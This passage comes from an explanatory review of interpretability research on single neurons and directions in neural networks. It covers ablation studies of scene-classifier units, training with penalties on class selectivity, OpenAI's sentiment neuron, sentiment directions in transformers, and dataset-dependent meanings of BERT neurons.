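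Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran two tests relevant to this problem. In the first, they removed random directions instead of units, again by rotating the layer. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed units, although in both cases they chose it from the same number of classes.

In the second, they trained five copies of the scene classifier from different random starting weights. They used the units of three copies to learn a rule that predicts, from a unit's IoU with each concept, which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. For units in the other two copies, the rule was correct 38.67% of the time, with 365 possible classes. A rule based on concept labels could hardly do so well if the worst-hit class were mostly an accident of the test images. The labels therefore carry information about what a unit is for, though the prediction was wrong for more than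 60% of units.

Removing several units can eliminate almost all of a network's accuracy on a class. For each class, Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. The comparison with random units isn't quite fair, because the search chose units using the same validation images that supplied the final scores, so it could exploit noise in those images and random selection could not.

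### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by choosing units on the training images and measuring the damage on other images. They studied VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer.

For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone. They measured accuracy on a two-way test of distinguishing the class's pictures from pictures of all other scenes. The two groups were weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree.

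| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way score makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. By the same reasoning, it recognizes 28% without the top four units and 7% without the top twenty.

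The last row of the table shows the reverse test, which keeps only the 20 most important units. The network could still pick out ski resorts nearly as well as before, but it could do little else. So within this layer, these 20 units are close to both necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. The pattern held across the other classes, where removing a class's top 20 units lowered its two-way score to 53.0% on average, and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

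The 20 units most important for ski resorts also help the network recognize other scenes. Removing them lowered all-class accuracy by 0.7 points, and misclassifying every ski resort would account for at most 0.27 of that, so most of the net damage fell on other scenes. Classes also have to share units. Each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, but there are only 512 units, so the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that the units important to many classes matched human concepts best. Snow and trees, for example, are useful for recognizing many kinds of scene.

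### Choosing units by their labels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose the ski-resort units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on that class, and looked at their labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a few units matter a great deal to each class, but not that a label identifies those units. The layer might contain other units that match "snow" equally well and do nothing for ski resorts. To find out, a researcher would have to select all the snow units by label, predict which scenes the network will classify less accurately without them, remove them, and compare the result with removing equally active units that have other labels.

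The same paper does select units by label in another network, which generates pictures of churches. Bau, Zhu and colleagues ranked the units in one layer by how well their activity overlapped with trees in the generated pictures. Removing the top 20 reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. When they switched on 20 door units at chosen places, doors appeared readily on buildings but almost never in the sky or on trees, so the units' effect depended on the rest of the picture.

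The units were labeled first, and the intervention then confirmed the label, at least for a group of them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other parts of the network must also help produce trees. The result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, where a unit that responds to trees might have no influence on the answer.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran a test of this kind on AlexNet, an image recognition network. They trained it to tell images apart without labels, then added a final layer that sorted images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They used a separate set of pictures to find units throughout the network that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes, words or objects, and found groups for bodies, scenes and words the same way. They then set each group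 to zero, one at a time.

Removing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten worst-hit categories by an average of 53.2 points, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses. Prince and colleagues picked those categories using one set of images and measured the loss on another, so choosing the worst-hit categories didn't inflate the figure. Removing the scene units barely changed accuracy on the same ten categories. When they removed equally large groups of random units, no categories stood out.

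Units selected by what they respond to can therefore be important to a classifier. But the four groups were large, and in one layer they together contained more than a third of all units. The labels were also only a rough guide to the units' function. ImageNet has no category for faces, and the categories that depended most on the face units included several breeds of dog, along with seat belts and cradles. Removing the word units most harmed the classification of insects and of objects such as padlocks and wallets.

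### How good a match is good enough?

Freiesleben, a philosopher of machine learning, argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that none of this evidence shows that single units represent human concepts. He holds that part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks the labeled units meet both conditions poorly.

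He first complains that the overlaps are small. Even the best examples in *Network Dissection* have an IoU of about 0.3, and he finds no justification for the cut-off of 0.04. Some arithmetic supports him. If a concept covers as much of the images as the unit's marked area, where its activity is strongest, then at an IoU of 0.04 under 8% of the marked area lies on the concept, though this is still about 15 times what chance would give. At an IoU of 0.3, a little under half of it does.

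Low scores don't always mean a poor match, though. Because the method marks only 0.5% of all positions, a unit that responds only to sky would score at most 0.05 if sky covered 10% of the images. The scores therefore depend on both how accurate a unit is and how large its concept is. Bau, Zhou and colleagues reported that changing the cut-off left their ranking of networks the same. That supports the comparisons between networks, including the rotation test, but it doesn't justify calling a unit that barely passes a "detector".

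Results on new images are also mixed. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a unit in their scene classifier that matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. The network had not been trained on ImageNet's pictures or classes, but a simple threshold on this unit separated ImageNet airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting the two groups equally. Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest "bus" score in each of three networks and ran ImageNet pictures through them. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but buses made up less than 75% of the 60 images that activated each unit most, and one unit had no buses in its top 60.

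Freiesleben's second objection is that removing a unit has too little effect. He puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, which he calls relatively small. He also notes that up to 37 units in one network match "airplane", and concludes that removing them all would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. This is a doubtful guess, because the 37 units may be redundant, in which case removing all of them could do much more damage than removing one. In the ski-resort experiment, published three years earlier, removing 20 well-chosen units reduced accuracy on a class to close to chance, although those units were not copies of one detector.

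If its airplane units are redundant, the network can still rely on them as a group, but that doesn't show that any one of them represents airplanes. If the concept depends on 37 units together, Freiesleben is right that it isn't stored in one. Gale and colleagues similarly accept that removing selective units reduces accuracy on the matching classes more than on others, but suggest that these units respond to some unknown feature that is somewhat more common in those classes.

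Freiesleben says he would be convinced by a network in which individual units match human concepts and removing those units destroys the role the concepts play. Among the single units in the scene classifier, the waterfall unit came closest to meeting this standard. Removing it lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

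## Training networks with less class selectivity

When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the waterfall unit, their network became far worse at recognizing waterfalls. But the rest of that network had learned with the unit in place. A network that never had a waterfall unit might have learned to recognize waterfalls from many units that each respond to them weakly. Conversely, removing one of two redundant waterfall units may do little harm, even if the network needed to learn at least one of them.

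Researchers have to change how networks are trained to find out whether they need to learn class-selective units at all. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had led the original ablation study, did this at Facebook AI Research in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They trained some convolutional networks to have less class selectivity than usual and others to have more, treating each whole feature map as a unit.

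### Adding selectivity to the loss

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its loss. Leavitt and Morcos took the standard loss for classification, called cross-entropy, and subtracted a term for selectivity:

loss = −Σc yc log(ŷc) − α μSI

The network assigns probability ŷc to class c, and yc is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The first term is therefore small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. In the second term, μSI is the network's mean class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that the deeper layers, which have more units, would not dominate the mean.

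Training discourages selectivity when α is negative and encourages it when α is positive. The size of α sets how much selectivity counts relative to correct answers. Suppose a network has a cross-entropy of 1.80 and a mean selectivity of 0.35. With α at −1, its loss is 1.80 + 0.35 = 2.15. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 takes 0.13 off the loss, so the total still falls if cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. With α at −20, the same reduction takes off 2.6. With α at +1, the loss is 1.80 − 0.35 = 1.45, and higher selectivity would lower it further if cross-entropy stayed the same.

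Leavitt and Morcos recalculated the index for every batch of training images. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, each batch had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. They left the output layer out of the calculation because its units have to be class-selective. At each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds.

### Less selectivity and more

The networks could lose much of their selectivity at little cost in accuracy:

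| Network and images | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity, with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5% |
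| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1% |

A unit with a class selectivity index of 0.01 responds, on average, only about 2% more strongly to the class that activates it most than to the other classes, so nobody would call it a detector for that class.

Leavitt and Morcos interpret the improvement on Tiny ImageNet as a sign that ordinary training produces more selectivity than is good for the network. But many kinds of penalty can improve test accuracy by making it harder for a network to memorize its training images, and neither of the CIFAR-10 networks improved.

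Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tested. ResNet18 was significantly worse even at α = 0.1, and by α = 5 its accuracy had fallen to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy had already fallen by 5% at α = 0.7, when most units still responded to over 80% of the images. This suggests that the loss wasn't just due to units responding to very few images, which can raise the index since a unit that responds only to a handful of cat pictures gets the maximum score. Some of ResNet20's units had also permanently stopped activating, but accuracy still fell sharply when Leavitt and Morcos switched to a nonlinearity that prevents this.

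They also tried the penalty on a few layers at a time. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Reducing it in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems less necessary in early layers than in late ones.

All these figures are for ordinary test images. Meta AI (2020), in a public account of the work, also described a follow-up in which networks with less selectivity were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images deliberately manipulated to cause errors. Selectivity that seems unnecessary on one kind of test may therefore be useful on another.

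### Did the selectivity move?

The penalty applies only to individual units, so a network could in principle satisfy it without giving up any selectivity. It could rotate its activations, as in the example of the bed and lamp units, so that each unit mixes several classes while some direction still isolates one. It could also add a constant to a unit's output. A unit that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1. Adding 9 to both outputs lowers the index to 0.05, and the next layer can subtract the 9.

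Leavitt and Morcos first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to check whether the penalty had only rotated the activations. CCA compares two sets of activations by finding the weighted combinations of each that correlate most strongly. The resulting distance is zero if one set is a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other. Networks trained from different random seeds always differ somewhat, so Leavitt and Morcos used the distances between pairs of penalized networks as a baseline. If the penalty only rotated the activations, penalized networks should be about as close to ordinary networks as they are to each other. Penalized networks were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

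A larger distance shows that the activations differ, but not necessarily that they are less selective, so the second check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation that made the new coordinates most class-selective. They chose the rotation on one set of images and scored it on another, after subtracting each coordinate's minimum, which also removes any added constant. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity they could recover, even with the best rotation they found. They call the result an upper bound, but the true maximum may be higher because the search could have missed the best rotation.

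The last two convolutional layers were an exception in both networks. In these layers, the best rotation recovered about as much selectivity with a strong penalty as with none, so the selectivity seems to have survived in combinations of units. This is expected so close to the output, because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, and those activations have to contain directions that separate the classes. The experiment shows that single units in these layers don't have to be selective, but it doesn't show that the network can do without selective directions there.

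### The first epochs of training

Networks learn class selectivity even though they seem able to do without most of it. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. The network has four successive groups of layers, called modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch, or complete pass through the training images. In the first three modules it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last it stayed high.

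They then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules at different times, with α at −20:

| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start onward | Much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 5 onward | Almost the same |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

Starting the penalty after one epoch was about as harmless as starting it after five. A weak penalty of α = −1 did no visible harm even when applied from the start, which fits the earlier results on smaller networks. But encouraging selectivity in the first epochs made the network worse.

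Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity early in training is essential for a network to learn successfully, and that the selectivity left at the end is a vestige of this early phase. They speculate that this is because an untrained network behaves almost linearly, so its early layers can learn crude class detectors that later layers pass on. In support of this, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards.

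"Essential" is too strong, given the last row of the table. The network that went without selectivity for four epochs caught up after the penalty was removed, so missing the early peak delayed learning but did no lasting damage. The damage lasted only when a strong penalty was applied from the start and never removed.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues trained on batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes. If they computed the index on each batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, nearly every class would appear once or not at all, so a class average would usually be the response to a single image. The penalty would then reduce any unit's tendency to respond much more to some images than to others, whether or not the unit was selective for a class. This might well impair learning early in training.

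Their ablations also showed a limited role for the early selective units. In two of the first three modules, removing the most selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later. But removing random units did even more damage at every stage of training. The selective units were more important than random ones only in the last module.

These results qualify the conclusion of *Selectivity considered harmful* that class selectivity is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for classifying images. "Not sufficient" means only that making units more selective doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The claim that selectivity isn't necessary holds best for early and middle layers after the first epoch of training. At the very start of training, it holds only if the penalty on selectivity is mild or temporary.

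### Class selectivity is not feature selectivity

The index measures differences between classes, so the penalty affects some meaningful units much more than others. A wheel detector that responded equally to 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and to nothing else would have an index of 0.83, so the penalty would discourage it almost as strongly as a unit that responds to only one class. An edge detector that responds about equally to every class incurs almost no penalty. The index also averages each feature map over the whole image, so a unit that is active at the top for one class and at the bottom for another can score 0 even though its feature map distinguishes the two.

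A network with a mean index of 0.01 could thus still be full of units with a clear meaning, provided they detect things that all classes share. There is some evidence that such units matter. In Ukita's 2018 ablations, units with a strong preference for one orientation were more important than those without. Ukita also found that orientation selectivity correlated with how well convolutional networks generalize. Leavitt and Morcos accept that this demonstrates the importance of some types of selectivity, and point out that an edge is much less abstract than a class. Since Ukita's evidence comes from ablation and correlation, it doesn't show whether a network could learn to do without orientation-selective units.

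### The argument against cat neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that pictures of what excites a neuron encourage researchers to assume that the pictures represent the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

Ferenc Huszár gives an example of how the first assumption can fail. A neuron responds to pictures of random noise, which look like television static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain gray square. That square is the average of all the noise pictures, and the single most probable one if each pixel varies around gray according to a bell curve. But because thousands of pixels vary independently, practically no noise picture looks like it.

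Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to replace such pictures with predictions that could turn out wrong. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is a weak prediction, because such neurons could exist without being important. A stronger one is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, and will lower it more the more selective the neurons are. They contrast this with a rival prediction that if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron. Researchers would have to compare the two on new data, because a single neuron is itself a direction, so the best direction will always match or beat the best neuron on the data used to choose it.

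The paper suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. Meta AI wrote that if networks without cat neurons can recognize cats, "we shouldn't try to understand DNNs [deep neural networks] by focusing on cat neurons."

Networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity show that the task can be done without cat neurons, but not that ordinarily trained networks don't use them. An ordinary network may have cat neurons and rely on them, in which case explaining how it works still requires studying them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues, for example, found units for ski resorts that were important in an ordinarily trained network. Freiesleben cites the penalty experiments only as evidence that selectivity isn't needed for good performance.

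The face units studied by Prince and colleagues also count against the red-herring view. Image categories that activated those units more strongly lost more accuracy when the units were removed (a correlation of about −0.6). The correlation was nearly as strong (−0.54) when the researchers removed only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer. When they silenced face units in the first five layers, the next layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other categories, so later layers use the face units' signal. However, this evidence is about groups of selective units, and Leavitt and Morcos also suggest that researchers study properties that exist across neurons.

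Another defence of selective neurons is that they can help a network handle images unlike its training data. *Selectivity considered harmful* tested its networks on images much like the ones they had learned from. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) studies networks that must recognize a type of car from an angle missing from its training images. A neuron helps with this if it is selective for, say, the Ford Thunderbird and also invariant to viewpoint, meaning it responds about equally to that car from every angle. The paper scores each neuron by the geometric mean of its selectivity and its invariance. A neuron with 0.9 for selectivity and 0.1 for invariance scores 0.3, less than one with 0.5 for both. On this account, selectivity is useful only alongside invariance, which the class selectivity index doesn't measure. Blur and noise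 don't test for invariance to viewpoint either, so a network with little selectivity might do well on distorted images and still fail on unfamiliar viewpoints.

### Suppressing selective neurons in language models

Language models have no fixed set of image classes, so a similar experiment on them needs another measure. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic, or devoted to one concept. Its motivating example is a neuron for French text in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Switching off such a neuron increased the loss on French text in models of all three sizes tested, but by less in the larger ones.

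That result has the same weakness as all ablations of single neurons. A larger model may have more neurons that respond to French, and ablating one would then have less effect even if every one of them is monosemantic.

To detect monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues score each activation by its squared distance from the neuron's average, divided by the neuron's variance. If a neuron averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an activation of 5 scores 25. The score needs no labels and takes little compute. But it measures how unusual an activation is, not how many concepts cause it. A neuron that responds rarely but strongly to both French and recipes can score as highly as one that responds only to French.

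Their method then trains the network to activate the high-scoring neurons less and depend less on them when they are active. Wang and colleagues report good results from fine-tuning BERT and several other networks this way on language, image and physics tasks. But the second part of the method resembles dropout, since it trains the network to work without particular neurons. Any improvement could come from that rather than from having fewer monosemantic neurons.

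Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, moved the experiment to pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their method adds a regularizer-style penalty, so it is the closest counterpart to the image experiments. They report that the method was effective across tasks and model sizes. They also sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that a neuron's response to its best-matching feature stood out less in larger models. This supports the idea that selectivity declines with size, but not the idea that the decline causes larger models' better performance.

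The 2025 paper acknowledges, citing *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), that the score had lacked experimental validation. To validate it, Wang and colleagues picked the ten neurons in each model that best identified a feature, such as Python code, and found that these neurons scored much higher on their own feature than on other text. This result was almost guaranteed, because a neuron picked for its unusual response to Python will be far from its average on Python. They also compared these neurons with randomly chosen ones, which scored lower. A harder test would compare them with neurons that respond just as rarely and strongly, but to several unrelated features.

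## The sentiment neuron

The best-known interpretable neuron in a language model tracks whether a text is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 neurons could classify film reviews almost as accurately as all the neurons together. Two years later, other researchers left that neuron out, and classification was hardly any less accurate.

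The model was a recurrent network, a common design for language models before transformers. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicted the next byte. After each byte, it updated a list of 4,096 numbers that served as its memory, and each number was a neuron. Each update depended on the whole list, so the value of one neuron could influence all the others at the next step.

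### One number for good and bad reviews

The network's training data did not say which reviews were positive. After training, Radford and colleagues ran labeled reviews through the network, recorded the neurons' final values, and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results. It was right on 91.8% of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, beating the previous record of 90.2%. They had trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it used surprisingly few neurons, which led them to the sentiment neuron.

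On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, the neuron's final values fell into two groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on these values classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every neuron. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this neuron held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

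The two percentages don't support that conclusion. They show that the neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying these reviews, but other neurons could carry the same information. If a hundred others did, adding them to a neuron that already gets 92.30% right would improve the result very little.

Radford and colleagues also had the model write reviews with the neuron fixed at 1 or −1. With the neuron at 1, one review began "Best hammock ever!" With it at −1, another included "A waste of time and money." All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

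This experiment changes the language model, so it is better evidence that the neuron affects the model's behavior than the classification results are. But it was informal. The paper prints five samples for each setting and doesn't report how often the tone changed or what happens when some other neuron is fixed instead.

The paper reports the single neuron's accuracy only on IMDB, so it doesn't show whether the label "sentiment" fits the neuron outside reviews. OpenAI wrote that the model performed worse the further a text was from the reviews it had learned from. On Yelp reviews of businesses, for example, a classifier using all the neurons reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a method based on counting short phrases.

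### Classifying without the neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) took the trained OpenAI model and fitted new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. They used SST, IMDB and two sets of short reviews, MR and CR.

| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
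| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving the neuron out lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the neuron can hinder classification. But that rise amounts to about two more sentences classified correctly in a test set of fewer than 2,000, which could easily be chance.

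Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 neurons picked at random. Most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so the other neurons must carry a good deal of information about sentiment, contrary to the claim that almost all of it is in one neuron. The sentiment neuron was still unusual, since they estimated that it took at least 100 other neurons to match it. When they retrained the language model from scratch, a strongly predictive neuron emerged again, this time with positive and negative reversed.

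In another experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review and classified the reviews again. Accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". These classifiers used the final values of all 4,096 neurons, so the experiment shows that the whole list is very sensitive to the last word read. It doesn't show how the sentiment neuron behaves by itself, although it is easy to mistake for a test of that neuron.

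The problem came largely from reading only the final values. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead averaged each neuron's values over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word added. An added word also had less effect in longer texts. One extra word lowered accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews by less than two points, although ten brought it close to 50%.

### What the removal test measures

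Donnelly and Roegiest ran every review through the intact language model, deleted the sentiment neuron's value from the resulting list of neuron values, and trained a new classifier on the rest. The new classifier could give more weight to any other neuron that carried sentiment. Its high accuracy shows that the remaining values contain sentiment information, but not that the language model ignores the sentiment neuron when it predicts text.

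The other neurons may even have obtained their information from the sentiment neuron. Suppose one neuron computes the sentiment of a review, and a hundred others partly copy its value at each step. A classifier trained without the original neuron can use the copies and do just as well. But if a researcher holds the original at −1 while the model generates text, the copies turn negative too, and so does the text. This would explain the results of both the removal test and the generation experiment. The other neurons could also have computed sentiment independently and produced the same results, as long as the sentiment neuron had enough influence of its own to change the text.

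Four different tests are possible here, and the two papers ran only two of them:

| Test | Run by | What a large effect would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the neuron out and train a new classifier | Donnelly and Roegiest | The other neurons lack the information |
| Leave the neuron out and keep the old classifier | Neither | The old classifier relies on the neuron |
| Hold the neuron at an extreme value while the model writes | Radford and colleagues | The neuron can influence the text |
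| Hold the neuron at its average while the model reads ordinary reviews | Neither | The model needs the neuron to predict text well |

The last test is the closest to the ablations Morcos and colleagues ran on image classifiers. Without that test, we know that the neuron can change the tone of the text, but not how much worse the model would predict reviews if the neuron were removed.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information encoded in neurons is not the same as the information a model uses. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) notes that removing a neuron and then retraining the language model tests whether the model needs that neuron to learn something, while removing it without retraining tests whether the model needs it to use what it has already learned.

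### Removing neurons from a translation model

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, measured how much retraining can hide. They studied recurrent networks for translation and language modeling, where a neuron is again one number in the network's internal state. They trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from these numbers, ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier, and then kept only a tenth of them. For English in a translation model, the accuracies were:

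| Neurons kept | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Highest-ranked 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

With the old classifier, the lowest-ranked neurons look almost useless. After retraining, they support an accuracy of 80.6%. A retrained classifier can therefore do well without neurons that the old one depended on heavily. (These accuracies overstate what the neurons reveal about grammar, since giving every word its most common part of speech already scores 91.6%.)

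Dalvi and colleagues also set neurons to zero inside the translation model, without retraining it. They first ranked neurons by how closely each matched a neuron in another, separately trained network, on the theory that different networks learn the same important neurons. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points.

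They then removed neurons in order of their importance for predicting parts of speech or categories of meaning. This did more damage than removing neurons from the bottom of the cross-network ranking, but less than removing them from the top. So neurons that carry linguistic information seem to matter to the translation model, contrary to what one might conclude from the sentiment neuron.

The comparison is lenient because removing the neurons at the bottom of the cross-network ranking does almost no harm. Randomly chosen neurons would have been a harder test. The experiment also removed neurons in groups, so it doesn't show that any single neuron was important. Still, some neurons that track a word's position in the sentence came near the top of both rankings, so in at least one case, neurons with a clear meaning were also among those the method identified as most important to the model.

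### From a neuron to a direction

A classifier that uses all 4,096 neurons computes a weighted sum of their activations, so it predicts sentiment from a direction in their activation space. On SST, Donnelly and Roegiest found that this classifier was 3.2 points more accurate than one using the sentiment neuron alone. Later researchers looked for such directions in transformers and tested whether the models use them.

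Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, searched for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models. One of their methods subtracts the model's average activations on negative adjectives, such as "dreadful", from its average activations on positive ones, such as "fantastic", which gives a direction pointing from negative to positive. Five methods gave similar directions, all spread over many coordinates.

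This is compatible with Radford and colleagues' finding of a single neuron. They had suggested that their network's design might encourage meanings to line up with single neurons, because some of its operations act on each neuron's value separately. The residual stream largely lacks such a privileged basis.

To test whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b label film-review sentences as positive or negative. They kept only sentences with a comma that the model labeled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then replaced the activations' value along the sentiment direction with its average, at every word and in every layer. Accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. A later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent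 Sentiment* (2024), repeats the test on full-length IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

There was no retraining after these removals, so the drop is evidence that the model uses the direction. But the direction came from a method that searches for whatever most changes the model's answers, which Tigges and colleagues warn could overfit. In a related test on Pythia-1.4b, they replaced a sentence's value along the direction with the value from a sentence of opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's answer 53.5% of the time with the trained direction, but only 17.4% of the time with a similar-looking direction computed more simply as the difference between averages.

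Random directions are also a weak comparison if they contain much less of the model's activity than the sentiment direction does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in two small Qwen models by removing a group of emotion directions from one layer and adjusting the removal so that it changed the activations about as much as removing random directions did. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing the random ones. On film reviews, the extra losses were smaller and not statistically significant. These small effects don't contradict the earlier result, because matching the size of the change can leave some emotional information in place, and the models' other layers were intact.

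*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a larger effect. Removing a direction for positive and negative emotion lowered Qwen3-8B's sentiment accuracy by 37.2 points, while removing random directions of equal length lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested.

Even a direction that the model relies on may capture only part of the difference between positive and negative texts. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of texts that described the same event with a good or a bad outcome. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, one shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between the paired activations. Some of the rest depended on how formal the text was or who it was for. When Du and colleagues used part of the rest to change the tone of Llama's writing, the text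 kept the requested sentiment 98.7% of the time. Much of what the shared direction misses may therefore concern how a text expresses sentiment rather than whether it is positive.

Single neurons can still help produce the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small whose output points along it, each handling a narrow case. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another responds to "but" after "not bad". In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), silencing the two to four most important MLP neurons in each layer sharply lowered activity along a model's emotion directions, and silencing up to 128 lowered it little further. The experiment measured internal activity, so it doesn't show how much the emotion in the model's writing would change.

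## BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to have a clear meaning in one collection of text but respond to something different in another. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active for song titles. On Wikipedia passages it was most active for historical events with dates, and in novels for characters taking objects out of containers.

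BERT reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. It places a marker token before each input and keeps a list of 768 numbers for every token. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the marker's list after the last layer as a summary of the sentence. A neuron here is one number in that list, so it is a coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron.

### Ten sentences at a time

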